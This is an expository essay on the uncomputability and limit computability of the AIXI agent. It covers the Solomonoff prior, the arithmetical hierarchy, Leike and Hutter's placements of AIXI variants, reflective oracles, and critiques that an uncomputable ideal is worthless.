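# What the Uncomputability and Limit Computability of AIXI Say About Practice

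## AIXI, the arithmetical hierarchy and the two misreadings

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal learning agent, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. The agent starts with no knowledge of its surroundings. It considers every environment that a computer program could generate, gives simpler environments more weight, adjusts the weights as evidence comes in, and at each step takes the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI is uncomputable, meaning that no computer program can carry out the definition exactly, however fast the machine is or however long it runs.

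The arithmetical hierarchy ranks problems by how far they lie beyond computation. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) works out where AIXI and several of its relatives belong in it. Such results support neither of two opposite conclusions that readers may draw about practice. The first is that AIXI is worthless because nothing can compute it. The second is that engineers can approximate certain versions of AIXI in practice because those versions rank low enough in the hierarchy. Explaining why neither follows requires some terminology.

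### Machines, programs and halting

A Turing machine, which Alan Turing described in 1936, is a simple abstract model of a computer. It has finitely many internal states and moves along an endless tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time according to a fixed table of rules. Most computer scientists accept that a Turing machine can compute whatever a step-by-step procedure can. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* entry explains, the tape is infinite and the definition sets no limit on time, so no function counts as uncomputable merely because it needs too much memory or time. Some functions are therefore computable in theory but not in practice, because computing them would need more memory than all the atoms in the universe could supply.

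A universal Turing machine can simulate any other Turing machine. Its tape holds a coded description of the other machine, followed by that machine's input, and the universal machine follows the described rules step by step, much as an ordinary computer runs software. For a given universal machine, a program is a string of bits on the input tape, and its length is the number of bits.

The halting problem is to decide whether a given machine, started on a given input, ever stops. No program can do this correctly in every case, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* entry gives the proof. If a program H always gave the right answer, we could build a program G that takes a machine's code number and uses H to check whether that machine halts on its own code number. G then loops forever if H outputs "halts" and stops if H outputs "does not halt". When G runs on its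 own code number, it does the opposite of what H predicts, which contradicts the assumption that H is always right.

Half of the halting problem remains easy, because anyone can confirm that a machine halts by running it until it does. But waiting can never confirm that a machine will run forever. The lower levels of the arithmetical hierarchy are built on this asymmetry.

### The Solomonoff prior

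AIXI's way of predicting is older than AIXI. Ray Solomonoff proposed it in the early 1960s, and the idea is to feed a universal machine random bits and look at what comes out. The machine has to be monotone, which means that it reads its input from left to right without going back and writes its output from left to right without erasing. The Solomonoff prior *M*(*x*) is the probability that the output begins with the string *x*. Since coin flips produce a particular program of ℓ bits with probability 2^(−ℓ), the formula is

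$$M(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*}2^{-\ell(p)}$$

The formula takes every minimal program *p* whose output on the universal machine *U* begins with *x*, weights it by one half raised to the power of its length in bits, and adds up the weights. A program is minimal if the machine has read exactly to its end when it writes the last bit of *x*. Without this restriction, the sum would count the same coin flips again for every longer program that extends a shorter one.

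If a 50-bit program prints a million alternating zeros and ones, *M* gives that string a probability of at least 2^(−50). A record of a million coin flips usually has no description much shorter than itself, so its probability is near 2^(−1,000,000). Troiani and Murfet (2026) write in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* that "the likely strings are those with many short explanations". An object's Kolmogorov complexity, written *K*, is the length of the shortest program that produces it. *K* is at most 50 bits for the alternating string and about a million bits for a typical record of the coin flips.

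Solomonoff induction turns the prior into forecasts by conditioning. After the string *x*, the probability that the next bit is 1 is *M*(*x*1) divided by *M*(*x*). In theory, these forecasts are very accurate. If the data come from a computable probability law, and a predictor that already knows the law makes *E* errors, then Solomonoff induction makes at most *E* plus a term of the order of √*E*. This bound rests on a property of the prior called dominance. For any monotone machine *T*, the prior gives each string at least a fixed fraction of the probability that *T* gives it when *T* runs on random bits. The fraction depends on the length of *T*'s code, not on the string. Solomonoff induction therefore eventually predicts well any pattern that a program can produce.

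Dominance also limits the effect of choosing an arbitrary universal machine to define *M*, since switching machines changes *M* by no more than a constant factor. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on AI beyond human level, adds that the choice is often considered irrelevant in the limit but may matter in practice. When data is scarce, a large constant can still affect predictions.

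### AIXI

A predictor only watches, whereas an agent acts. In each cycle *t* the agent takes an action *a*ₜ and receives a percept *e*ₜ, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward *r*ₜ. Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, picture a computable environment as a machine whose input tape receives the agent's actions one after another and which answers each with a percept. It may stop after a while or run forever. AIXI does not know which environment it is in, so it mixes them all:

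$$\xi(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})=\sum_{\nu}2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})$$

Here ν ranges over all lower semicomputable environments (a term explained in the next part), and ν(*e* ‖ *a*) is the probability that environment ν produces the percepts *e* in response to the actions *a*. An environment that takes ten more bits to describe than another starts with about a thousandth of its weight. The class includes machines that at some point stop producing percepts, and for these the probabilities of the possible percepts add up to less than one. Excluding them would be hard, because no program can separate the machines that always produce a percept from those that sometimes don't.

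For a lifetime of *m* cycles, and with *h* standing for everything that has happened so far, AIXI's choice is

$$a_t:=\arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\max_{a_{t+1}}\sum_{e_{t+1}}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}(r_t+\cdots+r_m)\;\xi(e_{t:m}\mid h,\,a_{t:m})$$

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. For each possible future up to cycle *m*, it adds up the rewards and multiplies the total by the probability that the mixture ξ, updated on the history, gives to that future under the agent's actions. It then works backwards from cycle *m*, summing over everything the environment might do at each step and assuming that the agent will always take the action with the highest expected total reward. AIXI takes the action that this calculation ranks highest for the current cycle. This alternation of maximum and weighted sum is called expectimax. For an agent with no fixed lifetime, a discount that shrinks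 distant rewards replaces the cut-off at *m*.

This line poses two separate difficulties. The first is the number of possible futures. With only two actions and two percepts per cycle, a plan twenty cycles deep already has 4^20 of them, about a trillion, though a computer could work through them all given enough time. The second is that no program can exactly compute ξ, the probability that weights each future.

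AIXI is also ideal in a narrower sense than the word may suggest. According to Genewein and colleagues, no other agent has a higher expected reward when environments are weighted by the universal prior, but AIXI does not earn the highest reward in every environment.

### What someone running the program can rely on

Suppose someone runs a program to compute the value of a function *f* at *x*. Three kinds of computability differ in what that person can conclude from the output.

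If *f* is computable, some program halts with an answer within any margin of error a person requests. For example, π is computable because a program can calculate it to any number of digits.

If *f* is lower semicomputable, some program takes *x* and prints a non-decreasing sequence of fractions that approaches *f*(*x*). Each fraction is a lower bound on *f*(*x*), but the output doesn't show how far below *f*(*x*) it is. The Solomonoff prior is lower semicomputable because a program can run all programs in parallel and add the weight of each one once its output is seen to begin with *x*.

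If *f* is limit computable, the printed values still converge to *f*(*x*), but they may rise and fall any number of times on the way, so no printed value gives a known bound on *f*(*x*). Solomonoff's forecast, *M*(*x*1) divided by *M*(*x*), behaves like this because the estimates of the numerator and denominator rise at different times, which moves the quotient up and down before it settles. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) formally defines the two weaker notions, which differ only in that lower semicomputability requires estimates that never decrease.

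Leike and Hutter compare the program for a limit computable function to an anytime algorithm, which a user can interrupt at any moment for a preliminary answer. That answer will be close to the correct one if the program has run long enough, but, as they note, we do not know how long is enough. A computable convergence bound is a second program that calculates in advance how long the approximation must run to reach a requested accuracy. No such program exists for the Solomonoff prior.

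The same notions apply to yes-or-no questions. A procedure can settle in the limit whether a machine halts by guessing "no", running the machine, and changing the guess to "yes" if it stops. The guess changes at most once and ends up right, but an observer who sees "no" can never be sure that it is final. The philosopher Hilary Putnam used the term "trial-and-error predicates" for predicates that can be settled by this sort of guessing.

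### Counting quantifiers

The arithmetical hierarchy sorts problems by the logical form of their definitions. A machine halts on an input if there exists a number of steps after which it has stopped. A program can check any particular number of steps by running the machine that far, so the definition is one "there exists" followed by a checkable condition. Problems that can be defined this way make up the level Σ1. The definition of never halting has one "for all" instead, so that problem belongs to Π1.

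Alternating the two quantifiers gives further levels. A Π2 statement has a "for all" followed by a "there exists". For example, "this machine halts on every input" means that for every input there exists a number of steps after which the machine has stopped. A Σ2 statement has the opposite order. For example, "this machine halts on only finitely many inputs" means that there exists a point beyond which, for all larger inputs and all numbers of steps, the machine has not stopped. Each additional alternation raises the level by one, and Stephen Kleene proved in 1943 that every level contains problems that no lower level contains.

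A problem is Δ*n* if it has both a Σ*n* definition and a Π*n* definition. The Δ1 problems are exactly the computable ones. A program can solve a Δ1 problem by searching for a proof of "yes" and a proof of "no" at the same time, since one of the searches must succeed. Joseph Shoenfield proved in 1959 that the Δ2 problems are exactly the limit computable ones. They are also exactly the problems a program could solve with a halting oracle, an imaginary device that answers every halting question correctly.

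To place a function with numerical values in the arithmetical hierarchy, logicians ask whether *f*(*x*) is greater than *q*, where *q* is a fraction. For a lower semicomputable function, the answer is "yes" exactly when there exists an estimate in the rising series that exceeds *q*, so the function is in Σ1.

| Level | Form of the definition | What running a program can yield | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
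| Δ1 | Both Σ1 and Π1 | A final answer with a known error | The digits of π |
| Σ1 | There exists … | A confirmed "yes", or an estimate that only rises | Halting on a given input; the Solomonoff prior |
| Δ2 | Both Σ2 and Π2 | A guess, open to revision, that settles in the end | Solomonoff's forecast of the next bit |
| Π2 | For all … there exists … | In the hardest cases, guesses that may never settle | Halting on every input |

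The last row marks a real boundary, because Δ2 is the highest level that an ordinary Turing machine can approach. For example, suppose we guess whether a machine halts on every input by trying the inputs in order, answering "yes" each time the machine finishes one and "no" while it works on the next. If the machine does halt on every input, the guess flips forever. Cleverer procedures exist, but none settles on the right answer for every machine. AIXI itself lies above Δ2, while an ε-optimal version, whose expected reward is always within a fixed margin ε of the best achievable, lies within it.

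### The two misreadings

The first misreading is that AIXI is worthless because it is uncomputable. AIXI is uncomputable, but concluding that it is worthless also requires assuming that a definition is useful only if some program can carry it out exactly, and no theorem about AIXI contains that assumption.

A milder version of this inference appears in the technical literature. Leike and Hutter (2015) posit that an ideal for a perfect agent has to be limit computable, and write that a model that isn't "would be useless to guide practical research". Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), repeats the requirement. Exact AIXI is not limit computable, yet the 2015 paper also credits it with having "inspired some impressive applications", which is hard to reconcile with calling such a model useless. Leike and Hutter present the requirement as a proposal about what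 an ideal should be like ("we posit"), and their theorems do not depend on it.

The second misreading is to infer from "this agent is limit computable" that "this agent can be approximated in practice". This confuses two senses of "approximate". Logicians mean producing guesses that eventually converge to a function, while engineers mean getting close enough before a deadline and within a budget. The abstract of Leike and Hutter's paper makes the confusion easy, because it says that AIXI is not limit computable and "thus it cannot be approximated using finite computation". A reader may reverse that claim and conclude that a limit computable agent can be built. In the paper, however, limit computability is a minimum requirement, and the remark about the unknown running time is already a reason not to treat it as sufficient.

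### Five questions

Both inferences run together questions that need separate answers:

1. Does a program exist that carries out the definition exactly?
2. Does some program produce approximations that converge to it?
3. How fast do the approximations converge, and can anyone know the rate in advance?
4. What do they cost in time and memory?
5. How well does a trained network do on the inputs it actually meets?

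An agent's proven level in the arithmetical hierarchy shows whether an exact program for it exists and whether an approximation converges. It does not measure speed, resource use or the performance of trained networks.

An approximation's speed, meaning how many rounds of improvement it takes to come within a given distance of the target, is easy to confuse with the resources those rounds use. An approximation could be excellent after ten rounds and still be impossible to obtain in practice if each round took a billion years.

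With unlimited computation, a program could play chess perfectly by searching the whole tree of possible games, so chess is at the bottom of the hierarchy. That program would take far too much computation to run, but strong chess programs still play well by searching a small part of the tree and evaluating the positions they reach.

Less is settled about universal agents. According to Genewein and colleagues, some algorithms approximate AIXI from below and improve with more computation, but brute-force versions need very rapidly growing resources for steady gains. No program converges to AIXI's exact choice of action in every situation, so it is safest to read their statement about approximation as one about how much reward an agent earns.

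A network with fixed weights and a fixed number of steps per answer is computable, whether the network is excellent or its weights are random. Genewein and colleagues suggest that training a very large network to predict internet text amounts to a resource-bounded approximation of universal prediction. Determining whether a particular network fits that description requires measuring what it does with particular data.

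## Where Leike and Hutter placed AIXI in the hierarchy

AIXI's place in the arithmetical hierarchy depends on which variant of its definition is used. The agent may plan up to a fixed last cycle or forever. It may have to take the best action, or any action within a small margin of the best. Some of the environments it considers can stop, so variants also differ in whether rewards from before the stop still count. Leike and Hutter placed these variants in the hierarchy in their 2015 paper. They later merged it with a companion, *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015), into a journal article, *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2017), which *Theoretical Computer Science* printed in March 2018.

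### The placements

Each placement combines an upper bound, the highest level at which the agent could lie, with a lower bound, which shows how hard a problem the agent's choices could be used to solve. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every possible history. It is Σ1-hard if a program can translate every Σ1 question, such as whether a given machine halts, into a question about which action the policy takes after some history. Π2-hard and Σ3-hard are defined the same way for those levels.

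The table adds two simpler agents for comparison, AIMU and AINU, which both know their environment. AIMU's environment is computable and never stops, while AINU's is only lower semicomputable and may stop. The iterative and recursive value functions are two ways of adding up future reward that differ only when an environment can stop.

| Agent | Value function | Horizon | Exact agent | ε-optimal agent |
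|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | Iterative | Infinite, discounted | Δ4, Π2-hard (gap) | Δ3, Π2-hard (tight) |
| AIXI | Iterative | Finite lifetime | Δ3, Σ1-hard (gap) | Δ2, Σ1-hard (tight) |
| AIXI | Recursive | Either | Δ3, Σ1-hard (gap) | Δ2, Σ1-hard (tight) |
| AINU | Iterative | Infinite, discounted | Δ4, Σ3-hard (tight) | Δ3, Π2-hard (tight) |
| AINU | Recursive | Either | Δ3, Π2-hard (tight) | Δ2, Σ1-hard (tight) |
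| AIMU | Either | Either | Δ2 (no lower bound) | Δ1 (tight) |

The bounds are "tight" when the lower bound rules out every level below the upper bound. This is easier to judge for policies than for other problems, because a policy takes exactly one of finitely many actions. A program that can confirm the chosen action can also rule out the others, so a policy in Σ*n* or Π*n* is also in Δ*n*. A Σ1-hard policy therefore lies at Δ2 or above, a Π2-hard one at Δ3 or above, and a Σ3-hard one at Δ4 or above.

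Leike and Hutter's lower bounds for AINU hold in environments they constructed for the proofs, and their lower bounds for AIXI hold only for specially chosen universal machines. For an arbitrary universal machine, they prove only that exact AIXI is not computable.

Both the 2015 abstract and the journal abstract state without qualification that AIXI is not limit computable. The proofs support this only for the iterative agent with an infinite horizon, on a specially chosen machine. For the exact recursive agent and the exact iterative agent with a finite lifetime, the lower bound is only Σ1-hardness, which a limit computable policy can also have. Whether these two agents are limit computable is therefore open, so the general claim that exact AIXI lies above Δ2 needs qualifying.

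The journal version gives the same bounds for AIXI as the 2015 version, so the gaps between the lower and upper bounds remain. It makes the recursive value function the standard one and corrects a definition and a proof in which readers had found errors. Two of its three open questions concern exact ties between actions. Leike and Hutter ask whether the iterative agent faces such ties infinitely often for some universal machine, which would raise the lower bound, and whether it faces them only finitely often for some universal machine, which would lower the upper bound.

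### The cost of an exact tie

An agent chooses among actions by comparing their values. An action's value is the expected discounted reward from taking it and behaving optimally afterwards, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Under the recursive value function, each value is a limit computable quotient. The numerator adds up future rewards weighted by their probabilities, and since no reward is negative, looking further ahead or computing for longer never lowers the estimate. The denominator contains the probability of the history so far, which a program can also approach from below. Estimates of the quotient therefore converge, as they do for Solomonoff's forecast.

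Suppose action α is worth 0.6 and action β is worth 0.4. Once both estimates stay less than 0.1 from the true values, α's estimate is always higher. If both actions are worth exactly 0.5, the order of the estimates may keep switching forever, and a program that follows the higher estimate would never settle on an action. Either action would be equally good, but as Leike and Hutter point out, the difficulty is detecting the tie.

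When the values are in Δ2, the statement "α is worth more than β" is Σ2 and "α is worth at least as much as β" is Π2. A rule that picks the best action and breaks ties by a fixed order of preference combines both kinds of statement, so it is in Δ3. The same reasoning works at every level, so the exact agent's upper bound is always one level above that of its value function.

For AINU, Leike and Hutter show that the extra level is sometimes unavoidable. They build an environment in which the agent faces numbered questions. We can take question *n* to be whether machine *n* halts on every input, which is a Π2 question. Action β gives a reward of 1 in every later cycle. The rewards for α depend on which of infinitely many hidden cases the agent is in, where case *i* has probability 2^(−*i*−1). In case *i*, α gives the same rewards as β if machine *n* halts on input *i*, and otherwise the environment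 stops and gives no reward. The two actions therefore tie exactly when machine *n* halts on every input. Ties go to α, so the agent's choice answers question *n*.

Very little reward depends on the answer. If the machine fails only on input 50, α is worth 2^(−51) less than β, which is less than a thousandth of a trillionth. An agent that always took β would also be optimal, and a trivial program could implement it. The exact agent is hard to compute here because of the convention that ties go to α.

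Allowing an error margin of ε removes the extra level. Leike and Hutter divide the range from 0 to 1 into steps of ε/2, assign each action a grid value within ε/2 of its true value, and use a fixed order to choose when several grid values qualify. For example, if ε = 0.1 and two actions are both worth 0.52, the grid values 0.50 and 0.55 both qualify. The fixed order selects 0.50 for both actions, and a fixed preference between the actions then breaks the tie, so the procedure never has to establish that their true values are equal.

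The margin does not always make the agent computable (Δ1). To prove this, Leike and Hutter choose a universal machine that gives heavy weight to one contrived environment. At a certain point in that environment, action α gives a reward of ½ in every later cycle. Action β gives a reward of 1 in every later cycle if a particular Turing machine halts, and otherwise the environment stops. The values of the two actions differ by at least ⅛, so an agent with a margin of 1/9 still has to choose correctly, and its choice reveals whether the Turing machine halts. A universal machine not designed for this proof might give the environment a tiny weight, and then the proof would not work.

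### Rewards in a world that stops

Hutter's original definition of the infinite-horizon agent uses the iterative value function. For each horizon *m*, this function multiplies the total reward up to cycle *m* by the probability that the whole sequence of percepts occurs, and then takes the limit as *m* goes to infinity. A sequence that ends before cycle *m* contributes nothing, even if the agent earned rewards before it ended, so in the limit only rewards in sequences that never end count.

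Leike and Hutter show how the iterative calculation fails in an environment that offers one choice. Action α gives a reward of 1, and then the environment stops. Action β gives a small reward ε, and the environment continues forever without further reward. To maximize reward, an agent should take α. With a horizon of one cycle, the calculation selects α. With a horizon of two or more, it values α at zero because the probability of surviving after α is zero, so the agent takes β. If ε is 0.001, the agent gives up 99.9% of the available reward.

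The recursive value function multiplies each reward by the probability of reaching that reward, not by the probability of surviving until the horizon. It therefore gives α its full value, and the agent takes α. The two definitions agree in environments that never stop, so AIMU has the same placement under both. They can differ for AIXI because its mixture includes programs that stop producing percepts. Leike and Hutter decline to debate whether an agent should believe that its world might end.

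Correcting the definition also lowers the agent's level. Under the recursive value function, a longer horizon can only add reward, so the estimates rise towards the true numerator. Under the iterative one, a longer horizon can also remove reward already counted, because some futures turn out to stop. The estimates can therefore fall as well as rise, and describing their limit takes another quantifier. This puts the iterative value function in Π2, its ε-optimal agent in Δ3 and its exact agent in Δ4. A finite lifetime avoids the extra quantifier because *m* is fixed and no limit is needed.

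In a variant of the earlier contrived environment, β gives a reward of 1 per cycle for as long as a machine halts on one input after another, and the environment stops at the first failure. If the machine halts on every input, β is worth 1. If it first fails on input 1,000, the iterative value of β is zero, so an agent using it has to determine whether the machine ever fails. The recursive agent still counts the rewards of the first thousand cycles. With a discount of 1% per cycle, those make up more than 99.99% of the total, so a late failure makes almost no difference to its choice.

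Solomonoff's prior *M* has the same weakness. It includes programs that print a few symbols and then stop printing, so its probabilities do not add up to one. Discarding these programs fixes this, but the companion paper shows that the resulting prior is not limit computable for some universal machines. Another fix is to rescale the predictions at each step so that they add up to one. The rescaled prior is still limit computable and predicts just as well as *M*.

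### What the levels leave out

The upper bound for the infinite-horizon agent falls from Δ4 to Δ2 because one revision drops the requirement to resolve exact ties and another changes how rewards are counted in worlds that end. These revisions don't reduce the computation needed to run AIXI, since the mixture still contains every program and planning still has to consider every possible future.

Being at even the lowest level of the hierarchy implies little about whether an agent is practical. The ε-optimal version of AIMU is in Δ1, as are addition and computing the digits of π. The proof cuts off planning at the point beyond which discounted rewards can contribute at most ε/2. With a discount of 1% per cycle and ε = 0.01, that point is 528 cycles ahead. If there are two actions and two percepts per cycle, exhaustive planning has to consider 4^528 futures, or about 10^318, even though the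 agent knows its environment in advance.

For any particular finite lifetime, the best policy is a finite table of histories and actions. Some program contains that table, so the policy counts as computable even if nobody can tell which program it is. To make the question of computability meaningful, Leike and Hutter had to ask about a single procedure that takes the lifetime as input and returns the policy.

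In both versions, Leike and Hutter observe that the margin ε can shrink at any computable rate as the agent goes along without changing the agent's level in the hierarchy. The agent's value then "converges rapidly" to the best achievable, where speed is measured in cycles of interaction. If the margin is 2^(−*t*) in cycle *t*, it falls below a thousandth by the tenth cycle. But the shrinking margin does not limit how long the agent takes to compute its tenth action.

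### Must an ideal agent be limit computable?

Leike and Hutter require an ideal agent to be limit computable, since they otherwise consider it useless as a guide to practical research. They word this requirement differently in the companion paper and the journal article, where they see no use in a theoretical answer that nobody can approximate "in practice, i.e., by a regular Turing machine". This wording conflates the logician's and the engineer's senses of "approximate", because a regular Turing machine has unlimited tape and time.

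Requiring an ideal to be limit computable still has some merit, because if no algorithm converges to the ideal, a longer computation need not bring anyone closer to it. The requirement also seems to have been useful. Leike and Hutter give the improved placement in the hierarchy as their main motivation for introducing the recursive value function, which replaced one that could make an agent throw away nearly all its reward.

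Exact ties can put an ideal above Δ2 even when nothing of value depends on them, so an ideal that isn't limit computable need not be a poor guide. The ε-optimal agents that are limit computable are also defined in terms of the exact ideal, because saying that an agent is within ε of the best achievable reward requires first defining that reward. "Useless" is therefore too strong a word for an ideal that isn't limit computable, although limit computability is still a reasonable thing to want.

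The requirement is only a minimum, but the second misreading treats it as sufficient for engineering. Δ2 includes functions that a program can compute quickly, functions that would take a program more than 10^300 steps, and functions that a program can only approach in the limit, with no computable bound on how long that will take.

AIXI sometimes explores too little ever to discover the best behaviour. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp adds phases of deliberate exploration, which begin whenever the agent expects to learn enough from them. Leike and Hutter replace BayesExp's exact components with approximately optimal ones and get a limit computable agent, with which they declare their goal achieved in the journal version. For suitable discounts, this agent's average shortfall from the best achievable value tends to zero in every computable environment. This long-run guarantee is strong, but it covers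 no finite stretch of time. As Leike writes in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* about guarantees of this kind, "the agent can be arbitrarily lazy" for any finite number of steps.

A theorist can also, more modestly, study ideals that have some convergent approximation, ignore how long convergence takes, and hope that the insights carry over to practice. The theorist then promises nothing about engineering, which avoids the second misreading. The risk is that different phenomena appear at different levels of computability, so an approach that looks promising at one level may be impossible at another, and a result about the limit may have no counterpart for agents with limited computation. Work on agents that reason about one another is a test case, because a construction there that seemed impossible to approximate turned out to be limit computable.

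### Reflective oracles

AIXI assumes that a program can generate its environment. No program can generate an environment that contains a second AIXI, so neither agent has a correct hypothesis about the other. Game theorists call a general form of this difficulty the grain of truth problem. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed that players of an infinitely repeated game who learn by Bayes' rule come to play almost an equilibrium, provided that each player's initial beliefs give some probability to what the others actually do. The problem is to find a large set of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that set. This is hard because enlarging a set usually creates new best responses outside it.

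*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, August 2015) introduced a device for this purpose. A reflective oracle answers questions such as "does machine *T*, on input *x*, output 1 with probability greater than *p*?", where *T* has access to random bits and may consult the oracle too. This could lead to a paradox like the one in the halting problem. Suppose *T* asks whether it will output 1 with probability greater than ½ and then does the opposite of what the answer implies. Any definite answer would be false. The oracle avoids the paradox by choosing its answer with a fair coin toss, so that *T* outputs 1 with probability exactly ½. This is consistent because the definition allows random answers when *p* equals the true probability.

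The original proof that a reflective oracle exists gave no way to construct one. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, recall that the resulting probabilities seemed as if they might lie outside the arithmetical hierarchy. In September 2016, about a year after the original proof, Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein proved in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that at least one reflective oracle is limit computable.

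Their proof lists all possible questions in order and searches for consistent answers. At stage *k*, a partial oracle answers the first *k* questions with probabilities that are multiples of 2^(−*k*). A program can check in finite time whether these answers contradict one another by running the machines the questions concern for *k* steps. If the answers pass, the search extends them to one more question with finer probabilities. If no consistent extension exists, it backs up and tries another branch. Each stage has finitely many options, so the search returns to any given stage only finitely often, and every answer eventually settles.

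The number of options is finite, but the first ten questions alone allow 1,025^10 possible partial oracles, or about 10^30. A user also cannot know when the search has backtracked for the last time. A computable bound on convergence would make this oracle computable, and Leike and colleagues note that reflective oracles are not computable.

Reflective oracles also handle ties in a new way. The agent asks the oracle whether a machine outputs 1 with probability above ½, where the machine's actual probability is ½ plus half the difference in value between α and β. The oracle answers "yes" if α is better and "no" if β is better. In a tie the probability is exactly ½, so the oracle may answer at random, and the agent can safely follow either answer. The resulting policy is exactly optimal, with no margin ε, and it is limit computable because the oracle is. Two changes to the setting make this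 possible. Policies may be random, and the oracle fills in missing probabilities so that no environment stops.

Leike and colleagues also show in the 2016 paper that convergence in the limit is an incomplete guide to behaviour. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. Leike and colleagues construct prior beliefs under which two Bayesian agents, neither of which knows the game, stay in a fixed pattern where one of them wins two thirds of the rounds. The loser could do better but never finds out, because its prior leads it to expect disaster if it deviates. Agents that use Thompson sampling, repeatedly picking a hypothesis at random according to its current probability and acting on it for a while, do approach an equilibrium.

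Wyeth and colleagues, in a manuscript dated September 2024 that appeared in August 2025, report that the 2016 paper had not fully stated or proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. They supply one, extend the limit computable construction beyond yes-or-no outputs, and use it to define an agent that predicts its own behaviour consistently. According to both abstracts, the results can be computationally approximated "arbitrarily closely". Under the 2025 paper's definition of limit computability, this means approximation to "arbitrary but unknown precision".

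The better placement does not appear to have led to any practical algorithm. Leike and colleagues call their results "purely theoretical", and Wyeth and colleagues use computability "only as a conceptual tool". Meulemans and colleagues build on reflective oracles to define ideal agents that model themselves as part of the world, and offer these agents as a theoretical model for thinking about present AI systems. Leike and Hutter credit AIXI with inspiring applications, but those applications date from 2011, four years before they published AIXI's place in the hierarchy.

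## The claim that an uncomputable agent is worthless

Many critics concluded that AIXI has no practical value because it is uncomputable, regardless of its exact level in the hierarchy. They give several arguments for this, and some contain a good point, but the conclusion doesn't follow.

### How critics put it

The shortest argument against AIXI is that it is useless because nobody can build it. In online debates about artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that can match people across a wide range of tasks), critics have called AIXI an empty formalism and objected that even a computer made from every atom in the universe might be too small to run a useful version of it. The second objection is about the amount of computing power needed, not uncomputability, and it would apply equally to perfect chess, which is computable.

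Another argument is that uncomputability is worse than slowness because it rules out even an approximation, whereas a calculation that would take billions of years may still have a good one.

Defenders often reply that every intelligent system, people included, approximates AIXI. Critics answer that this is only trivially true, because AIXI is by definition the best agent and so anything that works at all counts as an approximation to it. One critic compared this to calling a hot-air balloon an approach to landing on the Moon.

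Critics also complain that the theory diverts effort from practical work. If real AI systems turn out to be collections of special-purpose methods, studying agents with unlimited computing power may teach researchers little about those systems. *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration* (2022), which argues for building intelligence through open-ended exploration, takes a milder view. It grants that top-down definitions such as AIXI are useful "theoretical sounding boards" but adds that they "suggest no tractable path to what they describe".

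The computer scientist Pei Wang objects to AIXI even as an ideal. He defines intelligence as the ability to adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources. By this definition, AIXI is not a perfect form of intelligence, because its unlimited computing power removes the condition that makes intelligence necessary.

Goertzel (2021), in *The General Theory of General Intelligence*, takes a middle position. Goertzel describes two idealized agents, AIXItl and the Gödel machine, as extraordinarily intelligent but "physically infeasible". AIXItl is a version of AIXI with limits on time and program length, which make it computable, but it still needs too much computation to be feasible. The Gödel machine rewrites its own code once it has proved that the change is an improvement. Goertzel argues that general intelligence with limited resources relies heavily on "cognitive synergy", in which different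 learning processes share intermediate results and help one another out of dead ends. AIXI's formula contains no such mechanism, since an agent with unlimited computing power doesn't need one. Goertzel still considers it worthwhile to design practical systems as approximations of infeasible agents.

### The proof that no program is AIXI

Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI is uncomputable whichever universal machine defines it. Suppose a program *P* computes AIXI's action after every history. We can then write an environment μ that, in each cycle, runs *P* on the history so far and compares the result with the agent's action. The reward is 0 until the first mismatch and 1 in every cycle from then on, including the cycle of the mismatch, whatever the agent does.

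Since *P* always halts with an answer, μ is computable, and AIXI's mixture of environments includes μ with some positive starting weight *w*. Suppose *w* is one millionth.

Now let *P* act in μ. It always agrees with its own copy, so it never earns any reward. AIXI's mixture learns to predict the consequences of the actions AIXI actually takes. So if *P* is AIXI, the reward it expects from continuing with its policy must shrink towards zero, and after enough cycles it falls below one millionth on a scale from 0 to 1.

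Consider what the agent would gain by deviating at that point. In μ, it would earn the full reward in every later cycle, a value of 1. The agent also cannot have dismissed μ, because μ has predicted every percept so far with certainty, and a hypothesis that is always right never drops below its starting weight. Deviating is therefore worth at least one millionth, even if it earns nothing in every other environment. For the history *h* at that point, with *V*(*h*) standing for the highest reward that AIXI's mixture allows an agent to expect, this gives

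$$w \;>\; V(h)\;\ge\; V(h,\text{deviate})\;\ge\; w$$

which is impossible. So *P* is not AIXI.

By the same reasoning, AIXI would at some point depart from *P*'s choices in μ and collect the full reward from then on, while *P* would never receive any. So for every program there is a computable environment in which AIXI does better. But such an environment is peculiar, since it contains the program's own code and gives no reward as long as the agent follows that code. Every program, good or bad, has such an environment, so we can infer little from its existence about how well the program does elsewhere.

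Leike and Hutter's proof also helps answer a commenter on Cole Wyeth's forum essay *responses to all criticisms of aixi*, who claims that uncomputability introduces a contradiction into any proof that relies on AIXI. The contradiction in their proof comes from assuming that *P* computes AIXI, and it disappears without that assumption. Mathematicians reason consistently about many uncomputable objects, including the halting problem. The commenter is right, though, that a theorem about AIXI does not automatically apply to an approximation, which needs its own proof.

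### One program for infinitely many inputs

The theorem rules out a single program that gives AIXI's action after every one of infinitely many histories, but not one that does so for every history on a finite list.

An agent with a lifetime of three cycles, two possible actions and two possible percepts can face 21 different histories: one before the first cycle, four before the second and sixteen before the third. A policy is a table with one action for each history, so there are 2^21, or 2,097,152, policies. At least one of these tables is optimal by AIXI's standard, and a very simple program could store it and look up the actions, but the difficulty is finding out which table it is.

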